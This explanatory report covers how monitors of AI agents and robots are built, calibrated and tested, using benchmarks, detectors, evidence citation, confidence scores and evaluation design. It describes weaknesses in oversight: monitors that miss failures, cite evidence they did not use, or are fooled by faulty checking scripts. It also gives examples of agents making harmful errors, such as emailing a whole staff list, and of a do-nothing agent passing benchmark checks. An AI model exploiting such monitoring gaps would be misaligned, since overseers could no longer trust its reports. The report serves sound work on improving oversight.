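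The training data may explain this. A model can recognise some of the constructed failures just by noticing that the first and last images are identical, which is little help in recognising that a peg almost went in. The format may matter too, because Guardian was trained on images taken before and after a single step, and it did well only on the two sources in the benchmark that supply just a start and an end frame. The 86% also comes from single steps in a collection of kitchen recordings. Given 30 complete recordings from that collection, Guardian recognised only nine of the 30 failures.

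A narrow detector can still be useful on the robot it suits. Pacaud and colleagues had a real robot arm put food in a box, arrange fruit on plates and stack cups. A monitor checked each plan and step, and the robot could retry up to three times. The table shows successes out of 60 attempts. In the disturbed attempts, a person moved or swapped objects while the robot worked.

| Monitor | Normal conditions | Disturbed |
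|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 9 |
| InternVL3-8B, untrained | 28 | 25 |
| Guardian | 44 | 38 |

The untrained monitor helped when steps often went wrong but did harm when most went right. False alarms would produce this pattern, because when few steps go wrong, more of the steps the monitor interrupts are good.

#### I-FailSense

*I-FailSense* (Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) also paired successful recordings with wrong instructions from the same kind of task, such as "lift the blue block" for a recording of the robot lifting the red one. Its detector then judged 90% of new simulated recordings correctly. In a second simulated set, most failures were of a kind absent from the detector's training, such as dropped objects, and it detected 89% of all the failures.

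The second result is weaker than it looks because that set contained only failures, so a detector that always answered "failure" would have scored 100%. I-FailSense did tend to answer "failure" on real footage. Before training on real footage, its accuracy was 56% with one camera and 62% with two. The published figures for two cameras imply that it correctly labelled 92% of the failures but only 32% of the successes. After training on real footage, it reached 74%, slightly below the 75% that the general model Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored with no such training. I-FailSense is less than half that model's size, so it may still be useful where computing power is limited.

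#### RoboJev

*RoboJev* (October 2026) is a newer and larger project, trained on 52,598 robot attempts from many sources. Its main score is 95.2% on new recordings of the SO-101, a low-cost robot arm. The next table also shows its scores on other laboratories and robots, and on two SO-101 tasks that were not in its robot training. Those two tasks are also included in the first column. All figures are balanced accuracy. RoboJev and its base model received ten frames plus the last frame from any extra cameras, while the other models received only four frames.

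| Model | SO-101, all (268) | SO-101, two new tasks (80) | Other labs and robots (459) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 95.2% | 92.5% | 78.2% |
| JEV-27B-VL, its base model | 88.1% | 91.3% | 79.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 96.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8% | 96.3% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.5% | 88.8% | 74.4% |

RoboJev clearly beats its base model on the SO-101 overall, but on the two new tasks it leads by only one attempt. On unfamiliar robots the base model is slightly ahead, though that difference could be due to chance. So the training mainly helped RoboJev judge the kinds of tasks and scenes in its training data.

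Part of the training also kept RoboJev's answers close to its base model's on some of the data. A version trained without this constraint was worse at telling successes from failures on unfamiliar robots, with an AUC of 84.7, compared with 89.0 for RoboJev and 90.0 for the base model. Each version comes from a single training run, but the result fits *FailBench*, where the specialists had lost some of the original models' general ability.

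The good and bad reports about specialised detectors can both be true, because a detector can be very accurate on the robot, cameras and kinds of failure it trained on, and no better than a general model elsewhere. A developer with one fixed robot and a few hundred labelled attempts may well benefit from training a detector. Someone judging unfamiliar robots has little reason to prefer one of these five, or RoboJev, to a good general model.

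### Are the newest models better?

*FailBench* and *RoboJev* share two sources of footage, so their results can be roughly compared. On the SO-101 recordings, Gemini 3 Flash scored 71% and Gemma 78% in *FailBench*, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored over 90% in *RoboJev* with only four frames. The newer models had no such advantage on the footage from other laboratories and robots, where the four tested scored 74% to 79%, compared with 83% for Gemini 3 Flash and 78% for Gemma. The comparison is inexact because the two tests selected different recordings, and Navasardyan and colleagues dropped some of the ambiguous ones. Still, the newer models don't seem to judge robot footage reliably, at least when they receive only four frames.

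Models judge longer recordings less accurately. *ProTracer* (Dong, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 455 short recordings, averaging 12 seconds, and 100 longer ones, averaging 54 seconds. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 96% of the short recordings and 67% of the long ones. Even the 96% is less impressive than it sounds, because the published percentages imply that 406 of the 455 attempts were failures, so always answering "failure" would have scored 89%. The same answer would have scored 57% on the long recordings.

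Google's robotics model Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 did much better on the long recordings, scoring 88%. So robotics training can help, even though it didn't in *FailBench*. Google has since released a successor. According to *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), it judges success from raw video instead of snapshots, so it can catch spills and slips along the way. In Google's tests, it correctly identified the frame showing a critical event 91.3% of the time. It was less accurate at telling how far a task had progressed. Asked to place frames into five equal stages, it was right 57.4% of the time, compared with about 20% for guessing.

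### What the camera doesn't show

Even a better model can't determine an outcome that the footage doesn't show. For *RoboJev*, one person labelled 200 public recordings of robots and found no clear outcome in 65 of them. RoboJev scored 93.3% on the other 135. A monitor in real use would receive the unclear recordings too, and for about a third of these 200, the right answer would be that the video doesn't show the outcome clearly.

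More cameras can help. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) gives the example of a robot moving a pack of biscuits from a basket to a shelf, where no single view is enough to judge success. Pacaud and colleagues raised their model's accuracy on single steps from 72% to 83% by giving it several views instead of one, but only to 74% when they tiled the views into one picture. But a model can still fail to use a decisive view, as in the grapes example.

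*Learning When to See and When to Feel* (2026) points out that in assembly, the gripper often blocks the view of the parts it is joining. Small parts are hard to judge even when nothing blocks the view. In *Contact Harness* (2026), a vision-language model directs a robot that plugs in connectors. The paper reports that a Micro USB plug filled only a few blurry pixels, and the model couldn't tell whether the plug was resting on the right surface or had jammed.

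### Force, sound and arm movement

A robot's other sensors can often detect what a camera can't show. When a plastic clip snaps into place, the resistance rises and then suddenly drops. *A Coordinated Dual-Arm Framework for Delicate Snap-Fit Assemblies* (2025) compared sensors on about 500 insertions. A small neural network detected the snap with an F1 score of 0.87 from the force along the direction of insertion, and 0.86 from the effort in the robot's joints. Sideways force, touch pads in the gripper and sound all missed more snaps. Since joint effort did almost as well as a dedicated force sensor, some developers may be able to use signals their robot already records.

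Force readings can also be ambiguous, because a plug meets strong resistance both when it slides into its socket and when it hits the panel beside it. *CoTacWAM* (2026) therefore describes a detector that uses the recent history of force and movement to estimate whether the robot is making progress. It reports a failure only if its score stays above a threshold for some time, so a brief jolt doesn't trigger it.

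As early as 2020, Inceoglu, Aksoy and colleagues' *FINO-Net* combined colour images, depth and sound, and detected failures with 98.6% accuracy. They tested it on their own set of 229 recordings from one robot, so the caution about detectors tested on familiar data also applies here.

The models in *FailBench* did little better than guessing when they judged assembly tasks from images. *REASSEMBLE* recorded force and sound for the same tasks, but the obvious experiment of judging those 124 attempts again with these recordings has not been done. It would show how much of the difficulty comes from the cameras. Navasardyan and colleagues leave it to future work.

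The robot's own movements can show when something went wrong. In one of Dong and colleagues' recordings, the gripper opens too early at 13.7 seconds, but the scene looks normal until the contents spill at 16.4 seconds. A monitor with only the video would tend to report the spill as the start of the failure. Their system, ProTracer, adds the movement data to an ordinary vision-language model without any training:

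1. Software finds the moments when the gripper starts or stops opening or closing, or the arm starts or stops moving.
2. It selects video frames at those moments.
3. Fixed rules turn the movements in between into short sentences, for example that the gripper opened while the arm stayed still.
4. The model describes the frames, then combines its descriptions with those sentences to decide whether, when and how the attempt failed.

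The next table shows the results for the short recordings when Dong and colleagues removed one source of information. The underlying model was Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Input | Verdict correct | Start of failure found within 0.5 s | Type of failure correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video and movement data | 99.3% | 71.2% | 72.9% |
| Video only | 98.2% | 30.8% | 57.4% |
| Movement data only | 90.3% | 23.7% | 15.0% |

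The movement data hardly changed the verdicts but more than doubled the share of failures that the system timed correctly. The system needed the video to identify what had gone wrong. A test that grades only verdicts would have missed most of the benefit. On the long recordings, the system timed 40% of the failures to within half a second, compared with 9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. The system takes 40 to 60 seconds per attempt, so it is better suited to reviewing failures than to stopping them.

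### Reading the policy's internal states

Detectors that have to stop a robot often monitor its policy, the program that controls it, instead of the footage. *SAFECAST* (2026) describes how *SAFE*, a detector of this kind, works. At each moment, a small classifier reads the policy's hidden states, the numbers it computes between receiving an image and choosing a movement. The classifier turns them into a risk score r(t). An alarm goes off at the first moment when the score exceeds a threshold b(t):

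t_alarm = min { t : r(t) > b(t) }

The threshold varies over time because some moments look risky even in a normal attempt. Developers calculate it with conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs only the scores from a set of successful attempts. They choose a false-alarm rate, say 5%, and the method sets the threshold so that about 95% of similar successful attempts stay below it from start to finish. *FailureSpot* (2026) uses the same kind of threshold and tests whether the alarm sounds close to when the robot first goes off course.

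This limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the detector catches any particular share of failures. The limit also holds only if new attempts resemble the ones used to set the threshold. The same problems appeared when Dong and colleagues set three detectors to a 5% false-alarm rate on their short recordings, though these detectors read image features instead of the policy's hidden states. They caught only 35% to 45% of the failures, and one raised an alarm on 20% of the successes.

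Navasardyan and colleagues report that detectors that read hidden states become less accurate with clutter, different lighting, new objects or reworded instructions. *SAFECAST* recovers part of the lost accuracy by training the classifier on attempts where such changes were made deliberately.

Such a detector works only for the policy it was built for, and only if the developer has access to that policy's internals. It also gives a risk score instead of describing what happened. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) tries to make the internal signals more informative by matching them to named concepts, and tests this on several policies, including one that controls a real arm and hand. But these signals still describe the policy's processing and not the state of the table, so a user who wants to know where the apple ended up needs the footage.

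## Can a monitor point to its evidence, and does its confidence mean anything?

Anyone who doubts a monitor's report can check it against the footage, but watching all of it would defeat the purpose of having a monitor. Checking is quicker if the monitor gives a time and a part of the screen for each claim, for example "the agent addressed the message to the staff list (42 to 45 s, recipient field)". If a report has five claims, each with ten seconds of footage to watch, a person can check them all in less than a minute, even if the recording is ten minutes long.

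Citations let a person check what a report contains, but not what it leaves out. If the agent also deleted a folder and the monitor missed it, no citation will point to the deletion. Only the whole recording could support the claim that "the agent did nothing else."

### Scoring a time span

Researchers usually score a cited span by its temporal intersection over union (tIoU) with the true one:

tIoU = length of the overlap / length of the combined span

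Suppose a monitor cites 40 to 60 seconds and the evidence is at 50 to 70 seconds. The overlap is 10 seconds and the combined span, from 40 to 70 seconds, is 30 seconds, so the score is 10/30 = 0.33.

The measure penalises citing too much as well as too little. A monitor that cites a whole ten-minute recording for a 20-second event scores 0.03. But the score doesn't quite reflect how useful a citation is to a reviewer. If the agent picks the wrong address between 50 and 52 s, a citation of 46 to 56 s scores only 0.2, although it takes the reviewer straight to the mistake. A citation of 47 to 49 s scores zero, the same as one that is nine minutes off, yet a reviewer who watched for three more seconds would see the error. For short events, it makes sense to also count how often the error falls within a few seconds of the cited span.

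### Finding the first error

Song and colleagues marked the time range of the first error in 200 recordings from ExeVR-Bench, their test set for judges of computer use. Their own model, ExeVRM, predicted ranges that overlapped more with the marked ones, as measured by tIoU, than those of any other model they tested. Many of ExeVRM's training examples named the step where the mismatch appears, which gave it an advantage. The failures in those examples were constructed, so its lead might shrink on mistakes that agents really make, as its lead on verdicts did.

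The prompt for this task, given on lime-nlp's *ExeVRM* documentation page, asks for a time range only if the model rejects the recording, so when ExeVRM wrongly accepts the all-staff email, the reviewer isn't told where to look. The reviewer also has to translate any times ExeVRM gives, because each second of its video represents one action, however long that action took. The page sets a maximum of 50 frames, so a longer recording loses screenshots, possibly including the one with the error.

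The best evidence on how newer general models score comes from ordinary videos. *RVG-Bench* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,890 indirect requests. In one, the model had to find the action that made a burglar fall, which was a boy pouring water on the stairs earlier in the video. The videos average 108 seconds and the correct spans average 9.5 seconds. The table gives mean tIoU as a percentage, and the last column shows how many answers scored at least 30%.

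| Model | All requests | Find a cause or effect | Find what came just before or after | Answers at 30% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash | 49.6 | 38.5 | 71.1 | 68.0 |
| Seed-2.0-Lite | 47.0 | 36.8 | 64.2 | 62.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.4 | 31.3 | 63.5 | 61.1 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 41.9 | 28.9 | 57.9 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.5 | 28.2 | 50.9 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 26.3 | 14.5 | 41.0 | 35.0 |

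More than half of the requests depend on sound, which GPT-5.5, Seed-2.0-Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B did not receive, so their scores understate how well they could do on silent screen recordings. Gemini 3 Pro may have had an advantage because Gemini models drafted the requests and the spans, though people then checked them all.

The low scores on causes matter most for a monitor. "Which action caused the email to reach the whole staff?" is like the requests in the third column, where even the best model's spans overlapped poorly with the correct ones. The requests in the fourth column are more like "What did the agent do just before it pressed Send?"

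### Evidence for an answer

A model may answer a question correctly and still cite the wrong evidence. *Evidence-Backed Video Question Answering* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking models for the answer, the time spans that support it, and the outlines of the relevant objects throughout those spans. For example, a model asked why a person fell should cite the seconds when the ladder slips and outline both the ladder and the person. People annotated the correct evidence for 2,706 questions, outlining the objects six times per second of video.

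General models can't outline moving objects, so they described the objects in words and a second model, UniPixel-3B, drew the outlines. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the general models, but scored only 44 out of 100 for its outlines. Wang and colleagues mainly blame the general models' failure to identify the right objects. On 100 examples, UniPixel scored 25.6 with Gemini 2.5 Pro's descriptions and 44.7 with descriptions written by people. Gemini's descriptions were clearly worse, but UniPixel also limits the scores, since it scored low even with good descriptions.

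A multiple-choice version with 1,298 other questions avoids this problem. The model must pick the right time span from four options, and the right region from four pictures with different objects outlined. Guessing would give 25%. In the table, the first two columns come from the main version and the last two from the multiple-choice one.

| Model | Answer correct | tIoU of its own time spans | Picks the right time span | Picks the right region |
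|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.7% | 42.8% | 70.9% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 83.6% | 38.4% | 71.0% | 86.9% |
| OpenAI o3 | 82.6% | 30.6% | 50.7% | 84.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.2% | 27.2% | 78.8% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.2% | 30.5% | 70.3% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 76.2% | 20.5% | 45.4% | 71.8% |

The models answer about equally well but differ greatly in how well they find evidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash is the best at picking the time and by far the worst at picking the region. A developer who wants usable citations has to test times and regions separately, because accurate answers don't guarantee either.

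Gemini 2.5 Pro's citations would still save a reviewer some time, since on average 57% of the footage it cited was relevant. All the models in the table date from 2025, and their successors may do better. *EG-VQA* (2026), which asks models for timed descriptions of the evidence instead of outlines, also reports a large gap between correct answers and faithful evidence, even for strong proprietary models.

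### Did the evidence produce the answer?

A monitor can cite the correct evidence without having based its verdict on it. It might have accepted the agent's closing message and then searched the footage for a frame that fits. The multiple-choice test can't rule this out, because it covers the answer and the evidence in separate questions.

One result suggests that citing evidence and answering correctly are partly separate skills. When Wang and colleagues trained the 7B version of UniPixel on 160,000 examples with evidence, the tIoU of its time spans rose from 1.4% to 21.1%, but its answers improved only from 75.0% to 76.0%. Some of the tIoU gain may just reflect learning to give time spans at all, which the original model had hardly been trained to do.

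Researchers can test whether an answer depends on the evidence by hiding the evidence and asking again. Wang and colleagues did this with 200 examples, pixelating either the objects that people had marked as evidence or other regions chosen at random.

| Model | Original video | Evidence pixelated | Other regions pixelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.3% | 61.1% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 79.3% | 58.3% | 73.7% |

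Hiding the evidence lowered accuracy by about 20 points, while hiding something else lowered it by about 5, so the answers depended partly on the evidence. But both models still got around 60% right without a clear view of the objects that supposedly settle the question. They may have used the surroundings, guessed from what usually happens, or been lucky.

People chose which evidence to hide in this experiment, but a developer could instead hide the evidence that a monitor cites. If the monitor cites the recipient field at 42 to 45 s, the developer would blur the field there and wherever else the address appears, then ask again. A monitor that relies on the footage should then answer that it can't tell who received the email. If it repeats its claim, it must have another source, such as the agent's text. Blurring an unrelated part of the screen would show how much the blur itself affects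 the model's answers.

If the cited frame clearly shows the staff list in the recipient field, the monitor's claim is true, regardless of how the monitor reached it. But a reviewer who wants to rely on the next hundred reports without checking them needs to know that the monitor bases its answers on the footage.

### What a stated confidence means

In *Perception, Evidence & Efficiency for AI in the Physical World* (2026), Juan Carlos Niebles, who worked on Wang and colleagues' study, argues for systems that "show their work rather than just confidence". Confidence can still help a reviewer decide which reports to open first, if it is calibrated. When a calibrated monitor gives answers with 90% confidence, about 90% of them are right. If a developer checks 200 answers that a monitor gave with 90% confidence and only 140 are right, an answer with that score from that monitor has about a 70%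 chance of being right.

A useful monitor has to be calibrated and also less confident when it is wrong than when it is right. Of the 100 attempts from the start of the report, 80 succeed. A monitor that rates every attempt as 80% likely to have succeeded is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help the reviewer find the 20 that failed.

The Brier score reflects both qualities. For each attempt, it takes the stated probability of success p and the outcome y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and averages the squared differences:

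Brier score = average of (p − y)²

A lower score is better. If a monitor gives a 90% chance that the agent succeeded, that attempt adds 0.01 if the agent did succeed and 0.81 if it failed. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, and the monitor that always answers 80% scores 0.16.

#### CUAAudit

*CUAAudit* (Sumyk and Kosovan, March 2026) applied this to five models that judged computer-use agents. Each model received the instruction and the final screenshot, and returned a verdict with a probability of success. The test therefore measures how well models judge an end state, not how well they follow a video. The agents' attempts came from macOSWorld, Windows Agent Arena (WAA) and OSWorld, which runs on Linux. The benchmarks' own scripts supplied the gold labels.

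| Model | Accuracy, macOSWorld | Accuracy, WAA | Accuracy, OSWorld | Brier, macOSWorld | Brier, WAA | Brier, OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 71% | 77% | 0.058 | 0.091 | 0.074 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89% | 75% | 79% | 0.063 | 0.099 | 0.081 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 87% | 68% | 73% | 0.105 | 0.167 | 0.141 |
| InternVL-2-8B | 85% | 69% | 72% | 0.097 | 0.142 | 0.118 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 82% | 66% | 68% | 0.112 | 0.159 | 0.134 |

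All five models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones probably score higher. The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret without knowing what share of attempts succeeded. The differences between the benchmarks are more informative. Every model did much worse on Windows and Linux than on macOS, so a developer can't assume that a score on one operating system will hold on another.

Sumyk and Kosovan conclude that the two proprietary models are well calibrated and that the open ones tend to be overconfident. They also point out that accuracy and confidence don't always go together. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right more often than GPT-4o on two of the benchmarks, but its Brier scores there were slightly worse.

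GPT-4o's Brier score of 0.091 on Windows Agent Arena looks too good, however. If a verdict is whichever outcome the model rates above 50%, every wrong verdict adds at least 0.5² = 0.25 before averaging. GPT-4o was wrong 29% of the time, so its errors alone account for at least 0.073 of the score. To score 0.091, its confidence would have to average at most 56% when it was wrong and more than 80% when it was right. Reviewing its least confident verdicts would then catch most of its errors.

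The published spread is also too small. Sumyk and Kosovan define it as the standard deviation across tasks and give 0.006 for this score, but with that many wrong verdicts it should be at least 0.1. Until somebody repeats the measurement, these scores are weak evidence that a monitor's stated confidence is reliable.

#### When two monitors agree

Sumyk and Kosovan also measured how often pairs of models agree, using Cohen's κ:

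κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A κ of 1 means two models always agree, and 0 means they agree no more than they would by chance. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 0.76 on macOSWorld, 0.66 on Windows Agent Arena and 0.71 on OSWorld. The other nine pairs ranged from 0.54 to 0.69. For eight of the ten pairs, agreement was lower on both Windows and Linux than on macOS.

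Sumyk and Kosovan suggest treating disagreement between models as a sign that the task is ambiguous or that the screenshot doesn't show enough. That seems right, but agreement adds little assurance that the models are correct. On Windows Agent Arena, GPT-4o was wrong 29% of the time and Claude 25%. If each accepted about half of the attempts, a κ of 0.66 means that they agreed on 83% of them. Both would then have been right on 64.5% of the attempts and wrong on 18.5%. When they agreed, they would have been right about 78% of the time, compared with 75% for Claude alone.

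Some of these shared mistakes may be errors in the scripts rather than the monitors. Others are probably unavoidable, because the screenshot lacks the necessary information and a second monitor gets the same screenshot.

### Asking again

A check that takes less effort is to ask the same monitor twice about the same recording. Some verdicts on recordings of agents change on a rerun, and a reviewer should look at those first. An answer that stays the same is harder to interpret.

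*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the consistency of 18 models by asking each model 544 questions, six times per question. The questions are easy for people, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They come in 136 families of four, an original and three close variants. In November 2026, Kelly and colleagues reported that the top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try.

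A stricter measure requires a model to be right on four tries at all four questions in a family, or 16 times in total. For one question with c correct answers out of six, the chance that four randomly drawn answers are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A model that is right five times out of six has a single-try accuracy of 83%, but only a 5/15 = 33% chance of four correct answers. Multiplying the chances for the four questions gives the score for the family. The top five models averaged 85.8% on this measure, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%.

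This is much lower than 97%, but much higher than it would be if mistakes were random. A model with an independent 97% chance of answering each question correctly would get all 16 answers right in only 0.97¹⁶, or 61%, of the families. The mistakes must therefore be concentrated in certain questions. The counts for all 18 models support this, since they imply that a model that got a question wrong at least once did so in 3.7 of its six tries on average. Repeating a question exposes occasional slips, but a model that consistently misreads a picture will give the same wrong answer again.

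Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, although only 58% of the questions include an image. Extra reasoning also helped much less with perception than with text. Both results are a concern for monitors, whose work is mostly visual. The percentages don't carry over to monitoring, because the test uses single questions without video, and Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. People working alone and without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, so a human reviewer will sometimes misread a cited frame too.

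Asking a question in two opposite wordings, as *MoHallBench* does, can expose contradictions that repeating the same wording would miss, but neither method catches a consistent misreading.

### What each is worth to a reviewer

Suppose a monitor reports three times, with 95% confidence, that the agent emailed only Dana, and cites the recipient field shown from 42 to 45 seconds. A reviewer watches those three seconds and sees the staff mailing list in the field. The timestamp let the reviewer find the mistake, which the monitor's confidence and repetition had only made more convincing.

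The timestamp is the most useful evidence because the reviewer can check it without trusting the monitor. If it leads to a frame that doesn't show the recipient, the claim remains unverified, however confident the monitor is. If the developer has measured how often this monitor is right when it states 95% confidence on similar recordings, the reviewer can use that number to decide which reports to skip. Without that measurement, stated confidence can at most help rank the reports. Getting the same answer from repeated runs adds little evidence, but if the third run had named the staff list, the reviewer would have had a good reason to open the recording.

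## How should a monitor be tested before anyone relies on it?

A developer can learn how far to trust a monitor by running it on recordings that people have already labeled with the right answers. The test is useful only if the recordings, labels and scoring suit the monitor's job.

Suppose a team has an agent that does office work for customers in a mail program, a spreadsheet and, more recently, a calendar. The team has 400 screen recordings of the agent and wants a monitor to watch every future attempt, tell the customer what the agent did, and alert a staff member when something goes wrong.

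### List the claims the monitor will make

The team starts by writing down what it wants to rely on:

- The agent did what the customer asked.
- The agent sent these messages, to these people, with these files.
- The agent deleted, sent or changed nothing else.

A monitor needs a separate test for each kind of claim it makes, because it can be good at one and useless at another. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compares four automatic evaluators with human labels on 2,160 attempts from tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The evaluators did not all measure the same thing as "success", and none of them beat a constant answer of "compliant" at judging whether the agent had followed company policy. Testing them only on task success would not have revealed this second problem.

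The team also decides in advance how many errors it can tolerate, since a disappointing result is easy to explain away afterwards. The team wants the monitor to catch at least 80% of failures and accept at least 85% of successes.

### A general score can't replace the test

Picking the model with the best published score on video benchmarks would take less work than testing candidates directly. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such scores predict sensitivity to the order of frames. It studied reward models that rate AI-generated clips, so its results apply only indirectly to a monitor of agents.

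The benchmark pairs a generated clip with a copy that has one property changed, then checks whether the reward model scores the original higher. It has 8,000 such pairs and eight kinds of change. One kind cuts the clip into six segments and rearranges them so that none stays in its original position. The copy still contains every frame, so the model can detect the change only from the order of the frames.

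VideoReward, the best of nine reward models, preferred the original to the shuffled clip 60.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Two general models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-8B, did so 58.9% and 57.1% of the time. People preferred the original in all 45 pairs they rated.

Li and colleagues then ranked the nine reward models on five established benchmarks and compared each ranking with the one for shuffled clips, using Spearman's rank correlation:

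ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give a value near 0.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with shuffled clips | VideoReward's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoGen-RewardBench | Human preferences between generated clips | +0.15 | 3rd |
| GenAI-Bench | Human preferences between generated clips | −0.15 | 7th |
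| VBench-2.0 | Human preferences between generated clips | +0.09 | 9th |
| TemporalBench | Understanding of time in video | +0.37 | 1st |
| TempCompass | Understanding of time in video | +0.28 | 1st |

With only nine models, a correlation below about 0.7 could plausibly be due to chance, so the test can't rule out a moderate link. The model that did best on shuffled clips also came first on the two benchmarks about time, but the second-best, VideoScore v1.1, came seventh out of nine on them. A developer also couldn't have learned from any of the five benchmarks that even the best model would prefer the original clip only three times in five.

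A benchmark may measure something other than what its name suggests. Li and colleagues predicted the human preferences in GenAI-Bench using only the names of the two video generators. They were right 74.1% of the time, compared with 69.9% for VideoReward. A monitor's test has the same weakness if one agent supplies most of the successes and another most of the failures, because the monitor can then score well by recognising the agent.

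### Collect recordings like the ones it will watch

The team therefore needs recordings of its own agent working in its own programs, at the resolution the monitor will receive. For a robot, the camera positions should match too. Navasardyan and colleagues found such large differences between sources that an average across other people's robots poorly predicts the result for a new one.

Natural failures show what the agent gets wrong, but there may be few of them, and the agent may not yet have made its most serious mistakes. Staged failures can supply the missing examples, but they can also contain traces of how people made them, which a monitor may learn to recognise. For example, if staff act out the failures by hand, the pointer may move differently from the agent's. The team avoids this by staging successes in the same way, so that the traces appear in both.

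It also divides the recordings before anyone starts writing the monitor's prompt:

| Use | Natural attempts | Staged, in matched pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development: mail and spreadsheet | 110 | 30 | 140 |
| Test: mail and spreadsheet | 120 | 40 | 160 |
| Test: calendar | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The developers adjust the prompt and the frame rate on the first group only. Otherwise they would fit the monitor to the test, and the score would overstate how well it does on new recordings. Lù and colleagues likewise set aside 162 items for developing prompts. They kept both items of each matched pair in the same group, because one nearly reveals the other.

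Nobody uses the calendar recordings until the final test. They show how well the monitor works on a program its developers did not have in mind. A robotics team would instead hold out all the recordings from one robot or laboratory.

Simulated footage can help a robotics team choose between monitors. The 13 models in *FailBench* ranked almost the same on simulated and real footage, with a correlation of 0.95. But the benchmark has only two simulated sources, and the team can't tell from a good ranking how often the chosen monitor will be wrong on the team's own robot.

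### Settle the right answers

Two reviewers label each recording independently, and a third works with them to settle any disagreements. All three follow written guidelines. Sun and colleagues had their annotators use the programs before labelling and write down a reason for every verdict. The written reasons discourage snap judgments and give senior reviewers something concrete to discuss.

Reviewers should record their own answer before they see the monitor's, or they may adopt it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes using this procedure on 200 failed attempts by agents. People classified how each attempt ended and only then saw the label from an automatic text filter. The two matched in 91.5% of cases, and people had marked 11 of the 17 mismatches as ambiguous. Reviewers also need an "unclear" option, because forcing a choice in such cases would produce arbitrary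 labels.

The team also keeps the reviewers' original labels beside the final ones, following the example of *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*. The monitor's later errors are less worrying if they are mostly on recordings the reviewers disagreed about than if they are on recordings everyone found easy.

#### Unclear instructions

Suppose a customer wrote "Send the budget to the team." One reviewer takes "the team" to mean the five people on the project, and another takes it to mean the whole department. Both readings are reasonable, so the label depends on who reviewed the recording, and the monitor scores points for agreeing with that reviewer. The testers rewrite such instructions and have the agent try again. They can still use the old recording to test the monitor's account of what happened, because who received the email doesn't depend on what the customer meant.

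The team keeps recordings in the test when the instruction is clear but the footage doesn't show the outcome, because the monitor will meet such cases in real use. It labels them using the mail server or the saved files. If the monitor answers "can't tell", the team counts that as an alarm, since a person then has to look.

Reviewers can also apply requirements that nobody stated. Rosset and colleagues found that language models often invent such requirements when writing the criteria for success, which penalises agents that completed the actual task. Rosset and colleagues also mark some criteria as conditional, so that an agent asked to buy organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if those are unavailable, doesn't lose credit for not buying both.

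#### Faulty automatic checks

Logs and saved files can settle facts that reviewers miss, such as which version of the budget the agent attached. But the scripts that read them make mistakes as well. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had scored as failures:

| Benchmark | Recorded failures | Valid work rejected | Task impossible or broken | Unclear |
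|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

WebArena's checker rejected a correct list of book recommendations, and one OSWorld task required the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. Two AI models labelled all 150 attempts. People reviewed every disagreement and 30 of the agreements, so no person reviewed 46 of the final labels.

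Such errors make a good monitor look lenient. A perfect monitor would accept the 16 valid attempts, but each would count as a missed failure under the benchmarks' labels, so its fail recall would appear to be 134/150, or 89%. A developer who then made the monitor stricter would be training it to repeat the scripts' mistakes.

The audit covered only recorded failures, so it couldn't find failures that the scripts had accepted as successes. The table shows no errors for WorkArena, yet Abrich showed that its form check can accept unrequested changes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes some tasks in τ-bench, because success on those tasks means leaving everything unchanged. The OSWorld-Verified scripts seem to err mostly by rejecting successful attempts. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reports no false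 successes among the attempts the scripts accepted, while two annotators found 37 and 35 wrong rejections, 34 of which they both identified.

An easy first test of any checking script is to run it on an agent that does nothing. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) adds that if every agent fails a task in the same way, the task or the script is the first thing to suspect. Someone still has to inspect the case, because agents can share a weakness.

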